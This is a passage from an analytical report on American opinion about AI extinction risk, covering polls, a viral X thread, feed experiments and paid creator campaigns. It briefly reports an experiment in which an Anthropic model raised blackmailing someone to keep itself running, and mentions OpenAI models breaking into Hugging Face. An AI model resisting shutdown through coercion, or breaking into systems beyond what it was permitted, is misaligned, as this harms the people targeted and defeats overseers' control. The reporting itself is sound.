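| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | – | – | 36% | 1,110 |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% | 1,099 |

Concern fell by ten points, then recovered to within one point of its level in the first survey. The fall and the recovery are both too large to be sampling error, but sampling error could explain the one-point difference between the first and last surveys.

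Concern fell over a period that included Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the Center for AI Safety's statement and Jan Leike's resignation post. This is evidence against the idea that prominent warnings steadily raise concern, although concern might have fallen further without them. The recovery also started before the best-known posts of 2026. In a 2025 article, YouGov reported that concern about extinction had risen since March of that year, before Mrinank Sharma and Coxon resigned and before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

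The surveys aren't perfectly comparable. The 2023 surveys sampled US adults and the 2026 survey sampled adult citizens, though the two groups overlap heavily. The order of the questions may matter more. YouGov redesigned its question for another 2023 poll partly to avoid asking people about a pause in AI development first, since that might make them think more negatively about AI. If the April 2023 survey had this problem, 46% was too high a starting point and concern has grown slightly since.

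"Concerned" is also ambiguous. One person might be very concerned because they think extinction is likely, and another because it would be terrible, even though they think it's very unlikely. The question is therefore better for tracking changes in concern than for measuring how many people expect AI to kill everyone.

Surveys that track general attitudes to AI show mixed results. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has barely changed since. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited.

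Surveys by Bentley University and Gallup did find that attitudes to AI worsened in 2026, after two years of improvement. Nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, according to Semafor. That was in July, before Coxon's thread. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Answers to YouGov's extinction question followed a similar path of improvement and then decline, so they may partly reflect how people feel about AI in general.

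*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys that measure those general feelings in different ways. Every survey had more negative answers than positive ones, though the size of the negative group depended on the wording and on whether people could choose a middle answer, as 37% did in Pew's survey. This is good evidence that Americans dislike AI more than they like it. The comparison covers a single period, so it can't show whether they dislike AI more than they used to.

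### Do people who expect extinction treat it as important?

Many people who think AI could end humanity don't treat it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction from AI was likely and did not name AI as a top issue.

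By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues, or roughly one in thirteen of the 27% who expected extinction. Most of the 6% who ranked AI that highly, about four percentage points, had some other reason, such as jobs. These small shares are sensitive to rounding, but rounding can't explain the gap between 27% and 2%.

Some respondents who said the end of humanity was likely but named two other issues may have been thinking of the distant future, and some may doubt that their vote could prevent it. Others may have said "likely" without thinking much about it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade didn't show how badly the decision would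 hurt Republicans, because opinion moved only after the ruling.

Several other AI risks worry people more than extinction does. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the loss of privacy and 45% about the replacement of human jobs. A campaigner could therefore convince many people that extinction is possible without changing how they vote.

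### What did polls find after Coxon's thread?

The polls published in the weeks after 8 September 2026 seem to show widespread fear of AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September. The same day, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported, possibly from the same poll, that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll, published on 18 September, with similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

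The highest figure is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, where 73% were very or somewhat concerned. It is tempting to put this next to YouGov's 45% from the spring and conclude that concern jumped by 28 points in six months. But much of that gap comes from differences between the two polls. YouGov let people answer "not sure", and 18% did, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the unsure, YouGov's figure becomes:

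45 / (45 + 22 + 16) = 54%

That removes about a third of the gap. The questions also differ: Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while YouGov asked whether AI will cause the end of the human race. Many more people will agree that AI could be a threat than that it will end humanity. Some of Quinnipiac's respondents may also have been thinking of people misusing AI, since 52% were more concerned about misuse and 33% were more concerned about AI acting on its own. It isn't known how much of the remaining 19 points is a real change in opinion.

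Journalists also reported a sudden change. In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, an NPR story from 15 September, Brumfiel (2026) says that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged in the previous week. News coverage certainly became more fearful that week, but this doesn't show that the public did.

### Can the thread serve as a natural experiment?

A natural experiment is an event that researchers didn't arrange but that affects people almost as if they had. Coxon's thread looks like a good candidate because it appeared suddenly, on a known date, and had a very large audience. To use it, we need surveys that asked the same question before and after 8 September, preferably only weeks apart, and no other event in between that could have had the same effect.

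Quinnipiac's polls come closest to meeting the first condition. In both March and September, Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. Opinion on this question therefore stayed roughly the same despite the most talked-about AI warning ever posted on X and a summer of hacking incidents. But the question is about daily life, and someone could start to fear extinction without expecting AI to harm them day to day.

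YouGov's extinction question would be a better test. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the whole country. Liberals made up about 27% of the sample in a May poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026), and conservatives about 31%. If moderates' views didn't change, the national total rose by:

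0.27 × 19 − 0.31 × 1 ≈ 5 points

Starting from the 43% to 46% that YouGov found in 2023, this gives 48% to 51%, or more if moderates also became more worried. That is higher than April's 45%, but concern was already rising before Coxon's thread. It grew by nine points in the 16 months between late 2024 and April 2026, and a straight line through those two surveys reaches 48% by mid-September. A forecast from two surveys is crude, as is the estimate from ideology, but the two results are close enough that we can't separate an effect of the thread from the earlier trend.

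The polls are also too small to detect the effect that the thread could plausibly have had. YouGov's margin of error in April was 3.8 points, so the difference between two such surveys has a margin of about 5.4. At three views per person, Coxon's posts reached about 9% of US adults. If they made one in five of those people newly concerned, which would be a remarkable success, the national figure would rise by:

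0.09 × 0.20 = 1.8 points

The thread could have directly produced a rise of even 5 points only by converting nearly every reader who wasn't already concerned, so any large jump in September must have come mainly from news coverage or other events. Reliably detecting a 2-point change would take about 10,000 respondents in each survey. That is expensive but possible, since YouGov had twice that many in April 2023.

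The last condition is the hardest to meet. The window from April to September includes the Hugging Face attack, the July letter from AI company employees and several other disclosures about AI systems breaking into real computers. YouGov (2026) could provide a closer baseline with its AI poll of 25 to 27 July, conducted after OpenAI had taken responsibility for the attack. Its next big AI poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), ran from 18 to 21 September. Comparing answers to a question worded identically in both polls would exclude the effects of everything before late July, but it would not separate the thread's effect from those of the incidents announced in August and ten days of news about the thread itself.

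The difference between liberals and conservatives is a more useful clue, because exposure to warnings doesn't explain it on its own. Roughly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans use X, so if seeing warnings there were enough to raise concern, concern should have risen at least a little among conservatives. The September Economist/YouGov poll shows a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans saying that the risks of AI are very serious. People may be adopting the views of their own side's politicians, and President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Conservatives may also see the same posts but trust them less.

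Polls about the pace of AI can't show whether social media changed opinion on extinction risk either. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), a Pew report published in December, finds that Americans have become more worried that AI is moving too fast. But people can think this without fearing extinction, and many already thought it before the thread. In a January Fox News poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 59% said AI was moving too quickly. Britain can't serve as an unexposed comparison group, because the warnings made the news there too, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as the warnings.

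### What happens when researchers change people's feeds?

Polls can show that opinion changed while people were using social media, but not whether social media caused the change. To test that, researchers have to change people's feeds, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X in 2023. Their main finding was that the algorithm changed which issues people put first. This is relevant because The Argument's poll found that voters who expect extinction don't treat it as a top issue.

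Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. The study tested the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off among the 3,759 who already had the algorithm.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
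| Prioritising issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Calling the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Party loyalty and hostility to the other party | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The results in the first column are less certain than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be very small. But a combined index of all the questions about policy and current events also moved, by 0.12 standard deviations, so the result is less likely to be a fluke on one question. A small sample can't explain the results in the second column, because that group was three times larger. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed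 most or all of the time, so the effects on people who fully complied were probably a bit larger than those measured.

Turning the algorithm off apparently had no effect because people kept following the accounts it had introduced them to. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 3.7 points more likely to follow at least one conservative account.

This asymmetry helps explain why a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on political attitudes. The study took the algorithmic feed away from people who were used to it, which had no effect on X either. It didn't test what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed, so it can't show that feeds don't influence opinion. The platforms also differ, and a presidential election may be a bad time to look for small effects, since people are hearing about politics everywhere.

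Neither study measured views on AI, so applying them to extinction risk takes some guesswork. Political identity was hard to change in both studies, but in the X study, opinions about current events changed more easily. Views on AI extinction risk are probably more like opinions about current events, because most people haven't held them for long, though they may become harder to change if worrying about AI becomes associated with liberals. The algorithm that Gauthier and colleagues tested also promoted conservative content, and nobody has shown that X's current algorithm promotes warnings about AI.

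Even if it does, the national effect would be small. Suppose the algorithm raised the priority of AI by the same 4.7 points among every American adult who uses X. Since they are 18% of adults, the average across the country would rise by:

0.18 × 4.7 ≈ 0.8 points

An ordinary poll would not detect that. But the experiment also suggests that looking for a jump after a single post might miss X's most important effect. Someone who saw Coxon's thread in September may have started following a few AI safety researchers and might become more worried over the following year, and no pollster would think to connect that worry to the thread.

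### What else could be changing opinion?

Many other causes are possible, but a good explanation should fit the timing. Concern about extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024 and was rising again in 2025.

Using AI might make people worry about it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". But rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about how starting to use a chatbot affects a person. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) describes familiarity and negative feelings growing together in the US. By February 2026, 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly (YouGov, 2026). But use presumably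 also grew in 2023 and 2024, when concern about extinction was falling, so this explanation doesn't fit the timing well.

Fear of losing jobs fits better. Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked employed people three times whether they are concerned that AI may make their job obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026, much like the extinction series. Nearly eight in ten respondents to the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. People who fear for their jobs may become readier to believe other bad things about AI. Or improving AI systems may be causing both fears separately.

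The dispute over data centres is a strong explanation for hostility to the AI industry but a weak one for fear of extinction. A March 2026 Quinnipiac poll found that 65% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their community (Texas Scorecard, 2026). Opponents mostly cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). In another poll, reported by RealClearPolling, 29% said their biggest concern as AI improves was higher electricity costs, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. People angry about their electricity bills have a reason to want less AI, and might therefore answer a poll question about extinction more gloomily. But data centres became a national political issue too late to have started the rise in 2025.

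News of AI incidents has the same timing problem, since most of the serious ones came in the summer of 2026, but it could still explain part of any increase between April and September. Most participants in Engagious' focus groups that August had never heard of the Hugging Face attack, so it had probably not frightened the wider public by then. Coverage of Coxon's thread may have later introduced many people to it. If so, the thread and the attack changed their minds together, and the two effects can't be clearly separated.

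Films and books may explain why concern was already so high in April 2023. Less than two weeks after the pause letter, 46% of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Few of them could have learned the argument on Twitter by then, but nearly all had grown up with stories about machines turning on people. Those stories don't explain why concern later fell and then rose, unless a particular film or book reached a huge audience at the right time.

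### What data would separate these explanations?

Each explanation predicts that concern will rise first, or most, among different people.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X | A larger rise among X users who saw warnings than among similar people who didn't | Repeated interviews with the same people, plus records of their feeds |
| News coverage | A rise among people who follow the news, whether or not they use X | The same interviews, with questions about news habits |
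| Use of AI | A rise after people start using AI | An experiment giving randomly chosen non-users free access |
| Job fears | An earlier rise in occupations where AI is replacing workers | Repeated interviews, with details of each person's job |
| Data centres | A rise near planned sites, mainly in general dislike of AI | Large surveys matched with planning records |
| AI incidents | A jump after each disclosure, including those before 8 September | Daily polling |
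| Films and books | A rise among viewers or readers after a release | Repeated interviews before and after the release |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) already has part of this. It put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 adults from an online panel in February and March 2026, and to a similar number in June and July. It reports the results by age, party and use of AI. A further round after September, with a question about extinction that was also in the earlier rounds, would allow this comparison:

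effect of X = change among X users − change among similar people who don't use X

If concern rose from 45% to 53% among X users and from 45% to 50% among non-users, the estimated effect would be 3 points. Events that affected everyone equally, such as a television report on the Hugging Face attack, would not change this estimate. But X users probably also follow AI news more closely on other media, which could account for some of the difference. A sample of 1,320 would also include only about 240 X users, too few to detect a difference of 3 points.

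An experiment would avoid the first problem and could be large enough to solve the second. Researchers could pay several thousand X users to take part, ask a random half to follow ten accounts that regularly warn about AI extinction, and ask the other half to follow ten accounts about something else. Surveys after two months and after a year would measure how likely participants thought extinction was and where they ranked AI among political issues.

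## What do paid video campaigns achieve?

Most American adults don't use X. To reach them, groups in the AI safety movement have started paying video creators on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. For about a decade before that, the movement's wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on persuading elite institutions, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

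Sponsored videos get far more views than the sponsoring groups' own videos. There is much less evidence about what viewers believed or did afterwards, and most of it comes from those groups.

### Who pays, and what do creators have to say?

ControlAI, the nonprofit that briefs legislators, works with established channels. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that by January 2026 the group had made 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers in total. Some of these collaborations were free, according to Miotti, Amadori and Alfour in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*.

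The Future of Life Institute gives grants to creators. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* page invites applications from people who already have a following, especially if they would discuss AI safety regularly. The institute also has a much larger $8 million campaign that recruits ordinary people to talk about AI's dangers, according to *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The campaign's advertisements include a mother talking about her child's suicide, so they cover more than extinction.

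The Frame Fellowship trains creators in San Francisco. It covers their flights, housing, meals and production costs, and pays a stipend. The funding platform Manifund runs it with two partners, and ControlAI is among the organisations that support it, according to a fellow's fundraising page on Manifund. The first group of 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, met from January to March 2026.

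Frame required fellows to devote 60% of what they published in those eight weeks to AI's effects on society. Posts about unemployment could count, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mostly about AI and work. The Future of Life Institute's preferred topics in September 2026 included losing control of advanced AI and the industry's race to replace people. ControlAI has sometimes been more closely involved. Miotti helped write the script for a video by Rational Animations, an animation channel, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several drafts (Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video*).

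A sponsored creator doesn't have to agree with the sponsor. ControlAI paid for an episode of Hank Green's science channel, SciShow, but Green told the Post that he leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He has also interviewed people on both sides without sponsorship.

Viewers can take a payment into account only if they know about it. The Future of Life Institute requires the creators it funds to disclose its support, but the law often doesn't. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that no federal rule makes Americans disclose payments for political support on social media, and Fortune (2026) reports that only California and Texas require creators to disclose payments from political campaigns. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* documents undisclosed payments promoting the AI industry's side.

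The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in a September 2026 video that an agency had offered her money to warn that AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu, the script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. She refused. The agency wouldn't name its client, so her account doesn't show which group was behind the offer.

### How many people watch?

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 got a total of just over 8,000 views. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one paid collaboration got 1.6 million views and the SciShow episode got 1.8 million. Each got about 200 times as many views as ControlAI's own videos combined, although these two were presumably among the most successful of the 14 collaborations.

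Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, says a sponsor might pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views. At those rates, ControlAI would have paid between $54,000 and $126,000 for the SciShow episode, mainly to reach an audience that SciShow had spent years building.

Frame's fellows published more than 260 pieces in eight weeks, with an estimated 7 million views in total, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a post by one of Frame's founders. That averages about 27,000 views per piece, though a few hits probably account for much of the total. Smaller creators may be cheaper than advertising. A funding proposal on Manifund projected that 100 creators could get 11 to 14 million views for $55,000, or about $4 to $5 per thousand views, compared with a usual advertising price of $10 to $30 by the proposal's figures.

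A title can matter as much as the choice of creator. Spartz made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to keep itself running. Few people watched the video at first. He then found a detail in Anthropic's research paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. He can't know how it would have done under the old title, but creators often change titles because it works.

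The videos may have lost some accuracy in gaining the extra views. In the experiment, Anthropic's researchers had deliberately closed off the model's legitimate options, and Huxiu complains that short videos and headlines leave out such conditions. Someone who clicked to see an AI commit murder might still have learned something true, but the view count doesn't measure what viewers learned.

### How much attention does a dollar buy?

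In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by what donors get for their money. Both had an interest in the answer, since Abramovitch makes grants through Manifund, and Chen works there and later co-founded Frame. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, and they divide the total by cost:

score = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) / cost

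The first three terms estimate how many minutes people spent watching. The three Q terms are judgements about how much those minutes are worth.

| Factor | What it measures | How Abramovitch and Chen set it |
|---|---|---|
| Share watched | How much of the video the average viewer watched | Creators' own data if they supplied it, otherwise usually a third |
| Qa, quality of audience | How much it matters to reach these viewers | 1 for a random person anywhere in the world; usually 1 to 10 |
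| Qf, fidelity of message | How well a minute conveys something important | 1 for an average video by Robert Miles, a veteran AI safety YouTuber |
| Qm, alignment of message | How close the message is to what the donor wants said | From −1 (the exact opposite) to 1 (exactly that) |
| Cost | What it took to make the videos | Spending plus the value of unpaid time, minus revenue |

Qa can in principle be very large, and Abramovitch suggests a value of one billion for a video watched only by the US president. Qm depends on what the donor wants. A donor who most wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development.

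A reader of the post applied the unadjusted part of the formula to *Writing Doom*, a short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd:

507,000 views × 27 minutes × 1/3 ≈ 4.56 million viewer-minutes

4.56 million / $20,000 ≈ 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

However, $20,000 was the prize the film won, and its actual cost isn't known. Another commenter, the video maker Michael Trazzi, thought Shepherd had spent less than that in cash, but that the film would have cost more if she had charged for her time. If the true cost was $60,000, the result falls to 76.

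The quality factors can change the film's score per dollar even more. If Qa is 4 and Qm is 1, the film scores 456 with a Qf of 0.5 and 91 with a Qf of 0.1.

Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They calculate that YouTube advertising and a Super Bowl advertisement each buy about 8 ordinary viewer-minutes per dollar, and that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10. The comparison is uneven because only the channels' figures are adjusted for quality, but the channels also do well without the adjustment. Mox, one of Frame's organisers, cited a figure of about 120 ordinary viewer-minutes per dollar to promote its plan for a fellowship, calling it "attention arbitrage".

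### Which channels came out on top?

Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their content, scored highest. Polished videos of 5 to 30 minutes also scored well, while most long podcasts and short clips did not. Rational Animations came eighth because it had cost about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined.

Subtracting revenue from costs has a strange effect on this ranking. Cognitive Revolution had cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so Abramovitch divided its minutes by $250,000. If it had earned $740,000 from the same audience, its score would have been 25 times higher. Donors have reason to care whether a channel can support itself, but the higher score wouldn't mean that each donated dollar reached 25 times as many people. Abramovitch acknowledged that the podcast's revenue "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

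One reader, commenting on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* on a forum for effective altruists, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. The reader also calculated a combined score, the geometric mean of views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar, each relative to the average channel.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.85 |
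| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

AI in Context and Species do well in both columns. Trazzi's clips drop from first in one to fifth in the other, but only because the spreadsheet listed the wrong viewing time. He reported 4.15 million viewer-minutes, which gives 160 per dollar instead of the original 18, even using Abramovitch's estimate of his costs. With that correction, the clips would probably come first in both columns.

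### Are the numbers too subjective?

Trazzi also disputed the quality weights. Abramovitch gave the TikTok clips an overall weight of 0.1, and Trazzi argued for 1.0, citing an audience that was mostly over 25 and largely from rich countries. He had halved his first proposal after another commenter pointed out that people scrolling through TikTok seldom pay close attention. After the correction, the clips score about 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar with Abramovitch's weight and 160 with Trazzi's.

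Abramovitch gave Robert Miles's audience a weight of 12 because he asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers and all of them mentioned Miles first. He met about 46 of them around Mox and at a regular social event, and he conceded that this biased the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. Trazzi objected that people may name Miles first because Miles started first.

Miles said the calculation overstated his costs and understated his viewing time. He had received roughly $300,000 in grants, whereas Abramovitch had assumed $1 million, and the calculation left out his popular appearances on another channel, Computerphile. He put his real cost-effectiveness at 12 to 15 times the published figure. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Including unpaid time is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the omitted Computerphile viewers.

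Abramovitch and Chen responded to the general complaint about guesswork by publishing their spreadsheet so that donors could enter their own weights. Chen wrote that "it's good to have some made-up numbers", and Abramovitch didn't want the post to cause large shifts in funding. Explicit guesses are better than hidden ones, but when two informed people disagree tenfold about one weight, the exact ranking of the channels means very little.

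Another objection is that ten minutes of viewing may not be worth ten times as much as one. A commenter would rather 100 million people watched a two-minute introduction than 4 million watched for an hour. If value were proportional to time, 3.3 million hour-long viewers would match the 100 million. Abramovitch said he might also prefer the short video to 4 million long viewings, but not to 5 or 6 million. So even he values a minute of the long video roughly a fifth to two-fifths less than a minute of the short one.

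Spartz says that a view of a short video earns creators 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long one, and that short-form creators struggle to get their followers to buy or join anything. The lower earnings suggest that short videos are worth less to advertisers. But advertisers want sales, and a campaigner who only wants people to hear of AI extinction risk might still do better with short videos.

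Abramovitch and Chen also measured channels that had survived, and a commenter pointed out that a donor considering video in general should count failed channels too. The host of Doom Debates complained that dividing early costs by early views is unfair to new channels because it ignores their potential growth. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would predict a lot of it.

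The most important objection is that people can watch a video without changing what they believe or do. One reader compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out, when the aim is to prevent malaria. Abramovitch agreed that donors really want outcomes like career changes, protests and letters to the government, and treats viewing time as an imperfect proxy for engagement.

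The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory estimated that it had changed about 1.8 million people's minds about whether AI was an existential risk. He based this on the circulation of the articles it helped to publish and on conversion rates similar to those in its surveys, where an average of 22% of people had lastingly changed their minds. He admitted that his audience figures were probably too high. The conversion rate is a bigger problem, because survey participants pay attention to the article in front of them, while many newspaper readers will have skipped it.

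### Do viewers do anything afterwards?

The best evidence comes from a video by the animation channel Siliconversations that was entirely about emailing elected representatives. Trazzi reports that it led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. After talking to ControlAI's staff, he reports that it produced far more emails than the collaboration with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel. He credits the video's relentless requests to send an email.

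The 2,000 emails may have come from fewer than 2,000 people. According to Miotti and colleagues, more than 30,000 people have used ControlAI's tools to send over 200,000 messages, an average of nearly seven each. At that rate, about 300 people would have sent the 2,000 emails, or one sender for every 270 views.

ControlAI's other figures show how quickly numbers fall as the commitment increases:

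| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Displays of its messages in the US, paid and unpaid | About 200 million |
| Email subscribers | 180,000 |
| People who contacted a legislator | More than 30,000 |
| Supporters willing to spend five minutes a week | About 2,000 |
| People at its pilot events | Dozens |

If all 30,000 people who wrote to a legislator came from those 200 million displays, ControlAI needed about 6,700 displays for each of them. At $9 per thousand displays, which ControlAI uses as a typical price for YouTube advertising, that would cost about $60 per person. This is only a rough guide, since many of the displays were free and some of the people who wrote were British.

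Messages to legislators don't necessarily lead to political decisions. ControlAI says on its website that British lawmakers support its campaign partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you". But lgonza estimated a British rate of one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At that rate, the Siliconversations video would produce one or two signatures.

Larger creators have since started asking for signatures too. The creators leading Team Human's *#TeamHuman* campaign, who claim more than 300 million subscribers in total, ask people to sign a call for a global slowdown in AI through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety planned to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. Many people subscribe to several of these channels, so the real audience is smaller than 300 million, but the number of signatures would show how many viewers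 took some action.

Frame also has some evidence of action. Its fellows organised protests, built tools for contacting policymakers and started communities that gained over 100 sign-ups in their first week. Frame also reports that 60% of fellows later got funding or contracts from groups including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. This shows that AI safety organisations liked the fellows' work, but not that it influenced the public. The second group of 14 fellows, which started in September 2026, is more closely tied to these organisations, with six due to work with one of them (Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows*).

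Career changes are rarer but could matter more. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Robert Miles's videos, and Trazzi has met several people who discovered the field through his podcast. Some of them might have found the field anyway, since people who watch long technical videos about AI are already unusually interested in the subject. Still, if a video brings even one good researcher into the field, that could be worth more than thousands of emails, though it would barely affect a count of viewer-minutes.

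ControlAI wants to do this on a much larger scale. With $50 million a year, Miotti and colleagues would spend $16 million on advertising and hope to reach 2 million supporters within a year. About 2% of ControlAI's subscribers currently act on an emailed request. At that rate, one request to 2 million supporters would produce about 40,000 responses. If each person sent one email and legislators responded as they did in Britain, those emails would produce 20 to 40 more signatures. Miotti and colleagues estimate, "mostly by gut feeling", that this budget would give them about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence.

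## Can campaigning on social media backfire?

Some critics think that campaigning about AI extinction risk can do harm, beyond wasting donors' money if it fails. They say it splits people into hostile camps, provokes the AI industry into organising, damages the campaigners' own thinking and could inspire violence. Researchers have measured how hostile some online arguments about AI are, and campaign finance records show much of what the industry has spent on elections. Nobody seems to have measured how much the campaigners contributed to the hostility or the spending. The evidence that campaigning damages campaigners' thinking is personal testimony, and the evidence that it could inspire violence is mostly one criminal case.

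### Doomers against accelerationists

People on X often label one another "doomers" or accelerationists before finding out what anyone believes. On a forum for effective altruists, one person complained that discussions on Twitter were mostly about which tribe people belonged to, and made a chart for them to fill in with their actual views. Neither label fits the experts in Field's survey who thought that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks but also that people overstate those risks.

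Some people who worry about AI think the safety movement helped create its own opponents. In a debate on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, someone who knew people in both camps argued that safety campaigners had done much to turn e/acc from a loose group of mostly anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force. Many campaigners wanted to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and this gave the accelerationists an enemy. He had seen flags on which e/acc supporters dared the government to come and take people's computer chips. He had also met libertarians who had no interest in internet memes but sided with e/acc because they opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

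Others replied that people who want AI as fast as possible would have fought regulation anyway. He thought that Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for innovation could have gone into some other cause, such as Republican politician Vivek Ramaswamy's general opposition to regulation. When someone asked for more evidence, he couldn't think of any he could show them, and said he was relying on impressions from knowing both groups.

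Even if he is right, his examples are about what campaigners demanded, not their use of social media. Developers would have objected to limits on open-source models even if they had read about them in a newspaper. He advised campaigners to ask for less. For instance, he argued that someone who mainly fears the largest AI companies should not seek limits on open-source models, because trying to cover every danger provokes resistance that far outweighs the benefit. One reader objected that open-source AI was not mainly the work of hobbyists, since its biggest supplier was Meta.

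Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that heavy funding of the rival camps has polarised the field. As a result, she said, policymakers either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She thinks this weakens policy just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

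There are signs of agreement between the parties in Washington. The Senate bill of September 2026 had backers from both parties, and Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader both endorsed a declaration calling for human control of AI. Voters look more divided. In YouGov's polls, only liberals have become much more worried about extinction, but it isn't clear that funding or campaigning caused that gap.

### How hostile are the arguments?

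The best measurements of hostility come from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. They called 21 communities polarised because each existed to support, oppose or debate AI. The other four were large general forums such as r/ChatGPT. After removing deleted and very short posts, they had a language model label the rest. A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people want to leave the discussion.

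| Communities | Posts analysed | Toxic | Whom or what the toxic posts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 14,433 | 35.6% | 67.2% attacked opponents of AI |
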